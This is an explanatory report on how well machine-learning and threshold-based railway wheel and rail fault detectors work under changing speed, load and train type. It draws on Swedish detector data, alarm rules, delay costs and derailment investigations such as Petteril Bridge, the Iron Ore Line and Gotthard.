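# Reliability of machine-learning fault detectors for railway wheels and rails under changing speed, load and train type

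## What do wheel and rail fault detectors measure, and what does machine learning add?

A railway fault detector is a sensor system that finds damaged wheels or rails from the forces, vibrations, sounds or images that a running train produces. Sensors beside the track measure every passing wheel, while sensors on trains measure the track along the route. Established systems compare a force with a fixed limit. Researchers now also train machine-learning models on these signals, hoping to catch smaller defects and distinguish between types. Speed, load, train type, track condition and weather also affect the signals, so a model that works well on its training data may raise false alarms or miss damage when these conditions change.

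### The defects

A wheel flat is a flattened patch on a wheel's running surface, the tread. It forms when a wheel slides instead of rolling, because the brake has locked it or because leaves or grease on the rail have lowered the friction. Sliding wears steel away and heats the tread. The surrounding metal then cools the hot patch quickly, which can turn the steel there into martensite, a brittle form that promotes cracking (Fu, He and colleagues, 2023, *Recent Advances in Wayside Railway Wheel Flat Detection Techniques*). The simulations in *An Unsupervised Learning Approach for Wayside Train Wheel Flat Detection* (Mohammadi, Mosleh and colleagues, 2023) use a depth of L²/16R, where L is the length of the flat and R the wheel radius. Flats are shallow by this formula, and one 60 mm long on a wheel of 460 mm radius is only about half a millimetre deep. At 100 km/h, it strikes the rail nearly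 ten times a second.

Polygonisation is a periodic waviness around the whole circumference of a wheel. Its order is the number of lobes in one turn. A wheel of order 1 is eccentric, and at order 28 the waves are about 10 cm long. Iwnicki, Nielsen and Tao (2023), in *Out-of-round railway wheels and polygonisation*, attribute it to cyclic wear but add that nobody fully understands the mechanism. A vibration of frequency f, on a train at speed v, wears waves of length λ = v/f into the tread. One type of South African locomotive developed wheels with 20 lobes, which investigators traced to a joint vibration of motor and axle at about 56 Hz. At 40 km/h, that frequency gives waves of roughly 20 cm. On a Stockholm metro line, about 60% of the wheels had three lobes, and the suspected cause was the three-jaw chuck that gripped the wheels during machining.

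Shelling is the loss of pieces of wheel tread after rolling contact fatigue, the slow cracking of steel under repeated wheel loads. This fatigue also contributes to squats, which are local depressions with cracks in the rail's running surface. *A Numerical Simulation Study on Vertical Vibration Response for Rail Squat Detection* (2025) reports that squats usually occur on straight track where trains brake or accelerate, in wet tunnels, and at welded joints. Their cracks run at shallow depth through the rail head, and some then turn downwards.

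A growing crack can eventually break a rail. Trafikverket, the Swedish infrastructure manager, defines a broken rail as one in two or more pieces with a gap at least 50 mm long and 10 mm deep. Cold weather makes breaks more likely because it puts continuously welded rail under tension. A damaged wheel can also break a rail directly, though this is rare. *Towards improved regulations and procedures for damaged wheels* (Nielsen, Fehrlund and colleagues, 2024) describes a freight train that broke the rail in two places in northern Sweden in February 2019. One of its wheelsets had a flat 190 mm long and 8.5 mm deep. The nearest wheel detector was out of service that day. Later simulations estimated the likely impact forces at 570 to 630 kN, about the weight of 60 tonnes.

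### Beside the track and on the train

A wayside detector measures every wheel of every passing train, but only once per passage and only for an instant. A wheel is about three metres around, so the instrumented stretch of track must be at least that long to be sure of catching a flat. One fibre-optic array that Fu and colleagues review is about 3 m long for this reason. How often a given wheel is checked depends on the route. Sweden had 30 wheel impact load detectors in June 2024, and a steel wagon running between Luleå and Borlänge crosses six of them.

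A sensor on the train's axle box, the housing of the axle bearing, records every turn of its own wheel, and the regular repetition of a wheel flat's impacts makes them easier to find. However, every wheel needs its own sensor. For rails, onboard sensors have the advantage, because an accelerometer on a train covers the whole route on every run, while a wayside sensor covers only a few metres of track. Dedicated measuring vehicles already use this method, and researchers want to equip ordinary passenger trains so that each section of rail gets many more measurements. The mounting point strongly affects the signal. In the 2025 squat simulations, vertical acceleration fell in the proportion 10 to 1 to 0.05 from wheelset to bogie (the frame that carries the wheelsets) to car body.

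The classic wayside sensor is the strain gauge, whose electrical resistance changes as the metal beneath it stretches. Of the 30 Swedish detectors, 26 use gauges in eight weighing sleepers to measure the vertical force of each wheel. The other four use optical sensors clamped under the rail foot to measure how far the rail rotates as it bends. Another optical sensor, the fibre Bragg grating, reflects a narrow band of light whose wavelength shifts with strain. Electromagnetic interference does not disturb it, which is useful beside an electrified line. *Axle Sensor Fusion for Online Continual Wheel Fault Detection* (Lourenço, Osório and colleagues, 2026) reports that two such sensors a known distance apart give a train's speed and direction, and four on the rail web can also give the axle load.

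Accelerometers on rails or sleepers are small and cheap to install, and they measure the vibration a wheel impact causes, not the force itself. In one set of tram measurements that Fu and colleagues report, all 17 passes with wheel flats produced peaks above 35 m/s², and none of the 15 passes with undamaged wheels did. The sample was small and covered only one kind of vehicle.

All these sensors depend on the defect disturbing the contact between wheel and rail. On the Swedish Iron Ore Line, a force-based detector could find flats, large shelling and severe polygonisation, but it missed surface cracks, small shelling, mild polygonisation and flaws below the surface. Other instruments can detect some of these defects. Cameras photograph the tread, and in *Integrated Multiple-Defect Detection and Evaluation of Rail Wheel Tread Images*, a neural network tested on nearly two years of wheel pictures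 could take over about half of the diagnosis work. Ultrasonic probes send sound into the steel and pick up the echo from a crack, and Trafikverket tests its rails this way on a schedule. For squats, one research group used ultrasound for cracks 5 to 7 mm deep and eddy currents, which work near the surface, for cracks of 0.2 to 2 mm. The sensors in *Machine-Learning-Based Diagnostic Framework for Passive Ultrasonic Detection of Railway Wheel Defects* (Shaju, Southward and Ahmadian, 2026) send out no pulse and instead pick up, through the air, the ultrasound that a defective wheel emits. The study tests feasibility, and the method is some way from being ready for field use.

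### Four numbers from one passage

A wheel impact load detector reduces each wheel's passage to a few numbers. The mean load is the average force, in effect the wheel's share of the vehicle's weight. The peak load is the highest force during the passage. The dynamic load is the peak minus the mean, and the load ratio is the peak divided by the mean.

Suppose damage adds 100 kN to the peak load of each of two wheels, one under an empty wagon and one under a full one. The empty wagon's wheel has a mean load of 25 kN and a peak load of 125 kN, so its dynamic load is 100 kN and its load ratio is 5.0. The full wagon's wheel has a mean load of 110 kN and a peak load of 210 kN, so its dynamic load is also 100 kN, but its load ratio is only 1.9.

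Railways use the peak load to protect the track from heavy blows and the ratio to find, while a wagon is still empty, damage that could become harmful once it is loaded. The choice of measure affects which wagons trigger warnings. Nielsen and colleagues analyse a Swedish data set of 823 detector passages by wheelsets with damaged wheels. Most warnings were ratio warnings from wagons with axle loads of around 5 tonnes. No passage reached the 350 kN peak load at which Sweden stops a wagon, although several wheel flats were much longer than the 60 mm that the rules allow.

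### From a limit to a learned detector

A force limit uses one number and ignores the rest of the signal, including its shape and rhythm. The limit is also fixed. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (Bouketta, Niar and Ouarnoughi, 2026) reports that fixed thresholds can cause high false-alarm rates or missed detections when operating conditions or the environment change, or as components age. A learned detector uses more of the signal and sets its internal parameters from examples, which can be supplied in two main ways.

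A supervised classifier trains on signals labelled as healthy or as showing a particular fault. In *Wheel Defect Detection With Machine Learning*, Krummenacher, Ong and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers to detect flats, shelling and non-round wheels from vertical forces measured by strain gauges on the rail. One of their methods computes wavelet features, which describe how strongly the signal oscillates at different scales and moments, and uses a support vector machine, an algorithm that finds the boundary between the labelled groups. The other uses neural networks that derive their own features from the data. The trained classifier gives a new wheel a score for each kind of defect, and a threshold on the score determines whether the wheel is flagged.

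The main limit on machine learning here is a lack of good labels, because serious faults are rare and the records of them are rough. For the Swedish data, workshop staff had generally rounded flat lengths up to the nearest 5 mm, and an analyst had to work out by hand which two detectors each flat had appeared between. Passages below 40 km/h had to be excluded because the radio tags that identify the wheelsets were not reliable enough at those speeds.

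An anomaly detector avoids most of this by learning only what healthy signals look like. The version that Mohammadi and colleagues built for flats has four steps:

1. Each accelerometer record holds 70,000 values. An autoregressive model, which predicts each value from the 40 before it, condenses the record to its 40 coefficients, and these become the features.
2. Principal component analysis finds the combinations of features that vary most between passages. On the assumption that speed and load cause most of this variation, the method removes the largest combinations.
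3. The Mahalanobis distance merges the remaining features into one score, D = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)). Here x holds the features of the new passage, μ their healthy average and S their covariance, a table of how they vary together. A deviation counts for more in a feature that is normally steady.
4. The threshold comes from the scores of healthy passages. At a 1% significance level, and if those scores follow a bell curve, it lies about 2.33 standard deviations above their mean.

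With a slightly richer set of features, the method separated 113 healthy from 30 damaged simulated passages without error, even with a single sensor on a sleeper. The healthy trains ran at 40 to 120 km/h under six loading patterns, but every damaged train ran fully loaded at 80 km/h, so the test did not include a wheel flat under an empty wagon or at another speed. *Detection of Wheel Polygonization Based on Wayside Monitoring and Artificial Intelligence* (Guedes, Silva and colleagues, 2023) applies the same method to polygonised wheels.

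Other anomaly detectors replace the hand-picked features with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a signal and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on normal signals rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly, so the error can serve as the anomaly score. Lourenço and colleagues combine the two approaches. They learn the normal structure of accelerometer signals without labels, add wheel counts and strains from fibre sensors, and stabilise the scores with a small supervised classifier trained on few labels.

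Whatever the method, a detector can raise a false alarm by flagging a healthy wheel or rail section, or miss a fault by not flagging a faulty one. The false alarm rate is the share of healthy units that are flagged, and the missed-fault rate is the share of faulty units that are not. Lowering the detector's threshold reduces missed faults but increases false alarms. Both rates are hard to interpret without knowing the unit they apply to. A 1% false alarm rate per wheel would give an average of 2.4 false alarms per healthy freight train of 240 wheels, whereas the 1% level of Mohammadi and colleagues applies to a whole train passage.

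### Fault, drift and sensor drift

A detector's signal can change for three reasons. The first is a fault, such as a new wheel flat. The second is a change in operating conditions, such as heavier trains, a new timetable, a different wagon fleet or winter weather. This field calls such a change drift when it develops over time. The third is sensor drift, a change in the measuring equipment or the track under it that alters the readings even though the traffic is the same.

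Swedish records contain clear cases of the last two. At the Degerbäcken detector, between July 2020 and June 2024, loaded steel wagons on one type of bogie produced an average dynamic load of 16.9 kN, while wagons of nearly the same weight on another type produced 11.4 kN. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the brakes, since cast-iron brake blocks leave a rougher tread than composite ones. If an operator changed the mix of the two bogies, the average would change without any new faults. The sensor drift cases are at Mellansjö, where the detector had a software problem until March 2023, and at Hållsta, where it had a hardware problem in early 2024. Track settlement can also affect the readings. The oldest Swedish weighing sleepers are so deep that crews had trouble packing the ballast around them, and the track settled.

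A learned detector can confuse these causes because they all change the same signal, and its score measures only how unusual the signal is or how closely it resembles the labelled faults. An anomaly detector trained on loaded wagons may give an empty wagon a high score because its training data included no empty ones. A supervised classifier could come to associate light wagons with damage if it were trained on a mixture like the Swedish data, in which 645 passages came from unloaded wagons and 159 from loaded ones. Lourenço and colleagues observe that most deep-learning models for fault diagnosis are trained once, on the assumption that later data will resemble the first batch.

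Removing the influence of speed and load beforehand helps, but it can also remove part of the fault signal. When Mohammadi and colleagues applied their second step to wavelet features, the features lost much of their sensitivity to flats, and only merging them into one score restored it. Slow changes are even harder to handle. Bouketta and colleagues describe trend anomalies, such as progressive wheel wear, in which no single reading is abnormal and only the gradual shift points to a fault. A gradual change in traffic or an ageing sensor can produce the same kind of shift.

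Even specialists with years of data sometimes cannot explain why detector readings change. The dynamic loads recorded by Sweden's fibre-optic detectors vary with the season, regardless of bogie type, and they vary most under empty wagons. At Degerbäcken, which uses strain gauges, the monthly averages also rise in winter, and Nielsen and colleagues think there are too few severely damaged wheels to explain the rise. They do not know what causes the seasonal pattern in the fibre-optic detectors.

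## What happens after an alarm, and what do errors cost?

When a wheel's reading crosses a limit, the railway has to act before anyone knows whether a fault, a change in traffic or a failing sensor caused it. The train is still moving, and much of the Swedish network is single track, so a stopped train soon holds up others. Railways therefore set a procedure for each limit in advance.

### From reading to repair

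Trafikverket uses two alarm levels. A peak load above 350 kN from a coach or freight wagon, or above 425 kN from a locomotive, triggers a high-level alarm. A peak load above 280 kN, a dynamic load above 180 kN or a load ratio above 4.8 triggers a warning for any vehicle. Of the two equally damaged wheels compared earlier, the one under the empty wagon triggers a warning because its ratio is 5.0, while the one under the full wagon stays below every limit. Nielsen and colleagues add that since April 2023 an alarm has counted only if the peak load exceeds 150 kN, which sharply reduced the number of ratio alarms at Mellansjö. The peak load under the empty wagon is 125 kN, so neither wheel would now trigger a warning.

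The traffic controller tells the driver which axle and side triggered the alarm. After a high-level alarm, the train may continue only at reduced speed, as far as the nearest passing siding. Trafikverket therefore places detectors between stations or yards that have a side track and road access. In their chapter on the regulations, Nielsen and colleagues write that the crew must then uncouple the damaged vehicle, but in their summary they write that staff first inspect the wheel by eye and remove the vehicle if the damage is longer than 60 mm. The length rule does not depend on axle load or allow the vehicle to continue at reduced speed.

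After a warning, the train is allowed to continue to its destination, but the vehicle cannot leave again until certified staff have approved the repaired wheel. The freight operator Green Cargo, however, describes warnings as a service that imposes no restrictions.

The passenger operator SJ tries to act before its wheels reach Trafikverket's limits. It subscribes to the readings of all its wheels, applies its own thresholds for each type of vehicle and wheelset, and sends suspect wheels to the workshop to be turned on a lathe or replaced. Alarms for wheel damage stopped only one SJ train in 2023. This system depends on the detector matching each reading to the right vehicle by its radio tag. Detectors have picked up tags from a train passing on another track, and some rented locomotives carried the tag at the wrong corner. In such cases a correct measurement goes to the wrong vehicle's record.

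None of the 823 Swedish passages reached the 350 kN force limit, but in 267 of them the wheelset had a recorded flat of at least 70 mm, which exceeds the 60 mm length limit. Either the length limit is stricter than the track requires or the force limit is too high.

Evidence from the rails gives some support to the 350 kN limit. In 2021 Trafikverket began to require an ultrasonic test wherever a section of rail had taken five or more loads above the high level. No test led to a maintenance warning, and it dropped the requirement in 2024. It also recorded no rail breaks from damaged wheels in 2023. But one year is a short record for such a rare event, and a fixed force limit does not account for how cold weakens rails. Nielsen and colleagues would like to judge wheels by load alone, which would spare staff the inspection beside the track. But they do not know how accurate the measured dynamic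 loads are, and the same wheel flat can give quite different loads at different detectors.

Other limits are similar but not identical. The International Union of Railways (UIC) recommends a stop at 350 kN. Under American practice, railroads should replace a wheel above 90 kips (about 400 kN) wherever they find it, and one above 80 kips (about 356 kN) if the car is already in a repair shop. The US rail safety regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, endorses this practice in *Safety Advisory 2023-04; High-Impact Wheels Causing Damage to Rails and Track Structures* (2023), which is guidance and has no legal force.

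| Limits | Stop the train or replace the wheel | Lower level |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 350 kN peak (425 kN for locomotives) | 280 kN peak, 180 kN dynamic or ratio 4.8 |
| UIC recommendation | 350 kN peak | 300 kN peak |
| US guidance | 400 kN peak (90 kips) | 356 kN peak (80 kips), if already in a shop |

American railroads also use a "dynamic ratio", but it compares a car's loaded reading with its empty one, so a value of 5 does not mean the same as a Swedish load ratio of 5. The two countries' limits on flat length are close. *A fresh approach to monitoring wagon wheel health* (Bar-on, 2025) gives the US limit for a single flat as 63.5 mm.

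### What a stop costs

Trafikverket measures the consequences in hours of train delay. Inspections of vehicles and tracks, including those after alarms, caused about 1,000 hours of delay in 2023, up from about 300 in 2013. That was less than 1% of the roughly 137,000 hours of delay from all causes in 2023. The 1,000 hours cover inspections of every kind, so they do not show how much delay came from needless wheel stops. Trafikverket and the operators also use a tool that links wheel load alarms to delays. It linked 6,158 minutes of delay (about 103 hours) to these alarms from 1 January to 16 May 2024.

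The delay per alarm varies widely. From 1 March to 16 May 2024, 30 alarms caused 1,473 minutes of delay, an average of 49 each. Freight trains triggered 24 of them. In an example from SJ, a 17-minute stop near the Björnkulla detector in peak hours grew to 3,368 minutes once the delays to surrounding trains were included. The same reading can therefore cause almost no delay at night on a quiet line and more than two days of accumulated delay near a city.

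Green Cargo calculated that it cost 80,000 SEK when an empty wagon with a 50 mm wheel flat stopped at Via, about 70 km from the nearest workshop. Two locomotives stood idle for seven hours, and another had to come from Sundsvall to fetch the wagon. The company also paid for the drivers, an inspection patrol, the track fee for the extra train and rent on the wagon while it waited for a workshop place. Lost revenue was extra and can be larger. A one-day delay to another train lost Green Cargo 180,000 SEK in revenue. SJ puts the average cost of calling out a recovery crew at €2,500 to €3,500, and the cost of a case in which a vehicle needed a trolley for several days to reach a depot at €20,000. Such a convoy may move at only 10 km/h, which takes up track that other trains need.

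The alarm at Via was correct, because the wagon had a damaged wheel. The stop was needless only in that the flat was 10 mm shorter than the length at which a vehicle must leave the train. This matters for learned detectors, which are meant to find smaller defects. A model that reliably finds 30 mm flats saves money if the operator books the wagon into a workshop at the end of its run. If the operator stops the train instead, a more accurate detector leads to more bills like the one from Via.

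### Faults that got through

Railways lose far more when a damaged wheel keeps running, and the accidents differ in where the protection failed.

The Sunderbyn detector was out of service at the time of the two rail breaks near Boden, Sweden, in February 2019, so neither a lower alarm limit nor a better algorithm would have helped. One wagon had a wheelset with a 190 mm flat and another with a 180 mm flat on each wheel. The worse wheelset had 23 damaged spots, 13 of them flats longer than 60 mm. One rail break was at a weld beside a switch, and the other started in the foot of the rail, directly above the edge of a sleeper. The simulated impact forces were 1.6 to 1.8 times the stop limit, so a working detector should have raised a high-level alarm if the flats had already formed when the train crossed it.

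Detectors had found high-impact wheels before 30 coal cars derailed at Gothenburg, Nebraska, on 21 February 2023, but the response failed. The Federal Railroad Administration's preliminary finding is that high-impact wheels probably broke a joint bar, the steel plate that bolts two rail ends together. One car had a reading of 130.6 kips (about 581 kN) when it ran over that joint. This was 45% above the 90 kips at which industry practice calls for a new wheel, so the limit was not the problem. Detectors had already found high-impact wheels on the car in November and December 2022 and again in January 2023, but it stayed in service. Investigators also found eight other cars with high-impact wheels in the train.

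The derailment at Petteril Bridge Junction in Carlisle on 19 October 2022 exposed a gap in impact detection itself. According to *Freight train derailment at Petteril Bridge Junction, Carlisle* (2023), the official report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, one wheelset on a loaded cement train stopped turning, probably during an ordinary brake application on slippery rails near Dent, and then slid for 77 to 88 km. The sliding left a flat about 290 mm long on each wheel, worn 25 mm into the tread, with a ridge of unworn steel along the outer edge. This ridge, known as a false flange, caught in a set of points. Five wagons derailed and two fell off a bridge, one of them into the river. Nobody was injured, but the lines to Newcastle and Settle were closed for seven weeks.

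The further the wheel slid, the less likely it was to start turning again. Investigators estimated that a friction coefficient below 0.03 between wheel and rail was enough to start the slide, and that the brake application could have worn a flat of up to 70 mm. To turn again, the wheel had to lift the wagon over the edge of the flat, which takes a coefficient of more than 0.082 for a 70 mm flat and more than 0.12 for a 100 mm flat. The locomotive had averaged only about 0.11 on the climb from Settle, with sand on the rails.

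No wheel impact load detector stood on the train's route from Clitheroe to Carlisle. One near Motherwell had measured eleven of the wagons six days earlier and found small flats on two of them, but none on the wagon that later derailed. A detector on the route would not have helped, however well a model read its force signal, because a sliding wheel does not turn and so never strikes the rail with its flat. Impact detectors can help only if the wheel starts turning again, as happened in October 2017, when a wheelset on an oil train in South Wales locked, slid and then resumed rolling, and the train damaged about 40 km of line. Even then, a wheel can go from sound to the Swedish limit well before it reaches the next detector, since an experimental study that the Rail Accident Investigation Branch cites found that 20 seconds of sliding under a 19-tonne axle load makes a flat about 60 mm long.

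Other equipment did react at Petteril Bridge. Axle counters, which count wheels in and out of each section of track, probably failed to recognise a flange 20 mm deeper than normal. All three sections controlled from the Culgaith signal box continued to show a train after it had left. The rule book required signallers to stop and examine a train after such failures, but it used the term "track circuits", and only a separate glossary explained that this included axle counters. Culgaith had also recorded 30 axle-counter failures in 11 years, 20 of them affecting several sections at once, so the signallers assumed this was another equipment fault and prepared to reset the system. The train derailed ten minutes after passing the next box.

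False alarms teach staff to discount alarms, an effect that delay statistics do not capture. They have also affected the use of British hot-axlebox detectors, which look for overheating bearings. Some of these detectors also measure wheel temperature, but the railway generally does not let those readings trigger alarms because it has struggled to filter out false alarms.

Stewart (2024), writing for the British rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, reported that two of the investigation's three recommendations were closed by August 2024. Those two concerned the rules for stopping trains and for drivers looking back along them. The third, to study the risk that slippery rails pose to freight trains, was still open.

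### Cracked wheels

Two accidents in 2023 began with a cracked wheel, a type of fault that may leave the tread round until the wheel breaks.

On 17 December 2023, a loaded train of 68 wagons derailed on the Iron Ore Line while running from Kiruna to Narvik. Statens haverikommission's *Urspårning med godståg 9914 på Malmbanan* (2025), the official Swedish investigation, traces the accident to a fatigue crack of 20 by 14 mm on the back of a wheel flange, the raised edge that keeps a wheel on the rail. The wheel split suddenly from the crack to the hub, came loose on the axle, moved inwards and dropped inside the rail. It ran like this for 15 km without the driver noticing. It also passed cables laid across the sleepers to detect derailed axles, but did not damage them. Trafikverket had to replace about 26,000 concrete sleepers and put the cost of restoring the line at 500 million SEK. Traffic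 stopped for two months, according to High North News' *Cause of Extensive Iron Ore Line Derailment in Northern Sweden Found*.

The crack probably formed because the rail pressed on the flange in curves and a brake block rubbed against the flange and heated it, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Unusual wheel damage behind derailment on the Swedish Iron Ore Line*. The heated steel was first in compression, then went into tension as it cooled, and tension pulls cracks open. In Chalmers simulations, braking at 30 or 40 kW against the flange left almost no stress after cooling, while 50 kW left a tension of 28 MPa. An ore wagon's wheel normally brakes at about 30 kW on the descent to Narvik, so the damage needed unusual conditions. The wheel met the applicable standards, and the investigators found no fault in its maintenance.

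No impact detector could have given useful warning of this crack. The investigation concluded that neither the wheel damage detectors nor analysis of their data could have predicted the failure, as North Sweden Business' *Cause of derailment established* reports, and the train's operator agrees. A load detector responds to irregularities in the part of the wheel that rolls on the rail, but the crack was on the back of the flange. Trafikverket also places its detectors on straight track, at least 200 m from the nearest curve, where the rail does not press on the flange as it does in a curve. Once the wheel had split, the gap in its tread might have produced an impact, but only a detector between the break and the derailment could have caught it. The repair bill equals the cost of 6,250 stops like the one at Via, but lowering the alarm limit enough to cause that many stops would not have revealed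 the crack.

On 10 August 2023, a freight train derailed in the Gotthard Base Tunnel after a wheel of type BA 390 broke. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Full Impact Assessment for JNS TF Gotthard* (2025) puts the damage at about 150 million Swiss francs, and one of the two tubes stayed closed for more than a year. It is less certain than on the Iron Ore Line that an impact detector could have revealed the crack. A crack that has not yet changed the shape of the tread should barely change the force signal, so a warning would be unlikely. This is an inference from mechanics, not a finding about this wheel.

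By 2024, a European task force of regulators and railway companies had collected 23 cases similar to the Gotthard break, involving a related wheel type, BA 004, and comparable designs. Eight of them occurred after the railways agreed on countermeasures in 2019, and in some of these the measures seem not to have been in place. Another 14 cases have since come to light. Switzerland responded in September 2025 by raising the minimum wheel diameter from 860 to 864 mm and requiring checks every 50,000 or 200,000 km, depending on the type of brake block. Inspectors must also strike wheels and listen to the ring, and each wheel must carry a coloured stripe that shows whether it has overheated.

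## Why does the same defect give a different signal on another train or day?

A wheel flat usually shows up in the force signal, but the size of the signal changes from one passage to the next even when the flat stays the same. This is because speed, wagon weight, track stiffness and the part of the tread that touches the rail all alter the impact. A crack on the back of a flange may not show up in the force signal at all.

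### How a flat strikes the rail

A flat spot on a wheel hits the rail once per turn, so the strike rate is the train's speed divided by the wheel's circumference, f = v/(πD). A wheel 0.92 m in diameter strikes 7.7 times a second at 80 km/h and 11.5 times at 120 km/h. Workshops turn worn wheels down on a lathe, and at 0.84 m the same wheel strikes 8.4 times a second at 80 km/h. A method that looks for this strike rate therefore has to allow for wheel size as well as speed.

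A fresh flat is a straight cut across a circle, so a flat of length L on a wheel of radius R has a depth of d = L²/(8R), or 0.98 mm for a length of 60 mm. Repeated impacts soon round off the edges, so the flat grows longer while the depth at its centre hardly changes. Simulations of worn flats therefore use a smaller depth for the same length. Mohammadi and colleagues use L²/(16R), which is half the fresh depth. For a 60 mm flat, this equals the depth of a fresh 42 mm flat whose edges have worn back by about 9 mm on each side. *On wayside detector measurement of wheel–rail impact loads induced by wheel flats* (Mattsson, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) reproduces simulations that assume even more rounding, which would make a 60 mm flat only 0.32 mm deep. Flats of the same length can therefore differ threefold in depth.

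When the flat reaches the rail, the wheel loses some of its support and the force on the rail falls below the mean load. The suspension and the wheel's own weight push the wheel down into the gap, while the rail, now carrying less, springs up. Then the round part of the tread meets the rail again, stopping the falling wheel and lifting it within a few milliseconds, which produces the peak load. If the flat is deep or the train is fast, the wheel briefly leaves the rail.

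A rough calculation shows why weight and speed interact. At 80 km/h, a 60 mm flat passes the contact point in 2.7 milliseconds. Under a 22-tonne axle, about 108 kN presses down on each wheel, and half a wheelset weighs about 570 kg. Without support, the wheel would accelerate downwards at about 190 m/s² and fall 0.7 mm in that time. Under a 5-tonne axle, it would accelerate at only about 43 m/s² and fall less than 0.2 mm. Neither wheel would fall the full depth of a fresh flat. The calculation ignores the rail springing up, which closes the gap sooner.

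### Faster is not always harder

Several field tests found that the peak load from a flat rises with speed to a local maximum between 30 and 60 km/h and then dips. In one of them, the maximum moved to a higher speed as the axle load increased. This fits the calculation above, because a heavily loaded wheel can follow the shape of the flat at higher speeds. Mattsson and colleagues simulated flats 0.25 to 2 mm deep and found that the maxima and minima are sharper and occur at higher speeds when the flat is deeper.

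*Wheel-rail impact loads generated by wheel flats* (Mattsson, 2023) summarises two older Swedish tests of 100 mm flats under axle loads of 9 to 24 tonnes. The force never reached the 280 kN warning level, but it had a local maximum around 40 km/h, so slowing a train down can make the impact worse. When the force from a locomotive wheel exceeds 350 kN in air colder than −10 °C, Trafikverket's rules advise against running at 15 to 45 km/h.

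Load can also reverse the effect of speed. Jin, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic detection and evaluation of wheel flats in heavy-haul railway wheelsets*, simulated Chinese coal wagons at 10 to 80 km/h. Under an empty wagon, the force from flats shorter than 60 mm rose with speed, peaked and then fell, while under a full wagon it rose throughout. On these results, running trains faster could lower the readings of empty trains and raise those of full ones. However, in the Swedish tests the force also peaked under axle loads of 21 and 24 tonnes, so how force changes with speed under loaded wagons may depend on the flat, vehicle and track.

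### Weight, depth and worn edges

The weight of the wagon also determines how much extra force triggers a warning. An empty wagon with a 5-tonne axle load has a mean load of about 24.5 kN per wheel, so it reaches the ratio limit of 4.8 at a peak load of about 118 kN, when damage has added only 93 kN. A wagon with a 22-tonne axle load has a mean load of about 108 kN per wheel and reaches the 280 kN peak limit at a ratio of only about 2.6, after damage has added 172 kN. By this arithmetic, the ratio limit is the first to trigger up to an axle load of about 10 tonnes, the dynamic-load limit from there to about 20 tonnes, and the peak limit above that. Trafikverket's 150 kN minimum peak load narrows the gap, since damage under the empty wagon must then add about 126 kN.

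How the force from a wheel flat changes with axle load depends on the flat's shape. Mattsson simulated two real, laser-scanned flats. One was 75 mm long and 1.4 mm deep, close to the depth the formula gives for a fresh flat of that length. The other was 120 mm long but only 1.2 mm deep, with gently sloping edges, so it had probably started much shorter. At 100 km/h and an axle load of 25 tonnes, the shorter flat produced a peak load of 350 kN. The longer one never exceeded 238 kN, even at 140 km/h. The dynamic load from the shorter flat grew with axle load, while that from the longer flat hardly depended on axle load and was highest at 7.5 tonnes.

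The wheelset's own mass, called unsprung mass because no suspension separates it from the rail, made less difference. Turning the wheels down from their largest to their smallest diameter reduces the wheelset's mass from 1,137 to 904 kg. In Mattsson's simulations, the force from the lighter wheelset stayed just under 350 kN in conditions where the heavier one reached that level.

### Where the flat lands

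Wheels move sideways on the rail as they roll, so the rail may meet the deepest part of a flat at one detector and its shallow edge at the next. The signal also depends on where along the track the flat hits the rail, because the rail is stiffer directly above a sleeper than between two sleepers.

Maglio, Vernersson and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of railway wheel tread damage on wheel–rail impact loads*, varied both positions in simulations of one damaged wheel. At 100 km/h, with the same axle load, track and direction of travel, the peak load ranged from roughly 100 to 160 kN. The direction of travel also changed the force, because one end of the damage was steeper than the other. In Mattsson's simulations of the 75 mm flat, under a 25-tonne axle at 90 km/h, the worst position gave a peak load about 70 kN above the average.

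A detector records a wheel defect's strikes at only a few of the possible positions between sleepers. With sleepers 0.6 m apart, a wheel of 0.46 m radius covers 4.8 sleeper bays per turn, so each strike lands about 11 cm earlier in its bay than the one before. Eight weighing sleepers at that spacing cover less than five metres, enough for one or two strikes. Sweden's fibre-optic detectors cover about three turns of the wheel, so they are more likely to record a strike near the worst position.

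The impact position that gives the strongest signal also depends on the sensor. Erdozain, Blanco and colleagues, in *Operational Wheel Flat Detector in Railway Vehicles*, simulated a flat 60 mm long and 0.35 mm deep at 86 km/h. The contact force was 212 kN over a sleeper and 197 kN between sleepers, but rail acceleration was generally higher when the flat struck between sleepers, where the rail moves more freely. Acceleration also depended much less on vehicle weight than on speed and impact position. A model trained on force signals therefore cannot simply be applied to acceleration signals, even from the same wheels.

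The same researchers ran a metro vehicle with one small wheel flat past accelerometers on a working line. Over the first 20 passages, peak acceleration varied from about 60 to 120 m/s². Speed, payload and the point of impact all changed between passages, and the flat itself may have worn. They estimated from a model that the flat raised the contact force by only about 2%, so the test shows how much a weak signal can vary but gives little information about severe damage.

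In simulations by Maglio and colleagues, track stiffness affected loads less than speed did. At 140 km/h, more than doubling the stiffness of the support under the sleepers raised the highest peak load by about 20 kN, while slowing the train to 100 km/h on the stiff track lowered it by about 30 kN. At 55 km/h the stiffer track gave lower loads. Two detectors on different ground can therefore rank the same wheels differently, depending on how fast the trains run there. On the Swedish steel route, the detector at Degerbäcken stands on peat, where the track is soft but even. The track at Skorped is stiffer, but its stiffness and level vary within the detector area.

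### 823 passages in ordinary traffic

The Swedish study of 823 passages shows how these effects combine in daily operation. Mattsson used wheel-replacement records from a workshop in Luleå to trace 149 wheelsets with verified flats back through the data of six strain-gauge detectors. The wheelsets belonged to wagons that carry steel from Luleå to Borlänge and return empty, and the data cover December 2022 to March 2023. From each axle, she kept the wheel with the higher peak load. She then grouped the passages by flat length and load, and fitted a straight line of peak load against speed within each group. She measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in peak load that the line accounts for.

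| Flat length | Loaded passages | R² with speed | Empty passages | R² with speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–49 mm | 26 | 3.6% | 113 | 1.1% |
| 50–59 mm | 56 | 6.5% | 132 | 2.8% |
| 60–69 mm | 28 | 6.5% | 152 | 0.4% |
| 70–79 mm | 27 | 0% | 105 | 0.02% |
| 80–89 mm | 6 | 1.6% | 60 | 3.1% |
| 90–99 mm | 4 | 29.5% | 27 | 33.1% |

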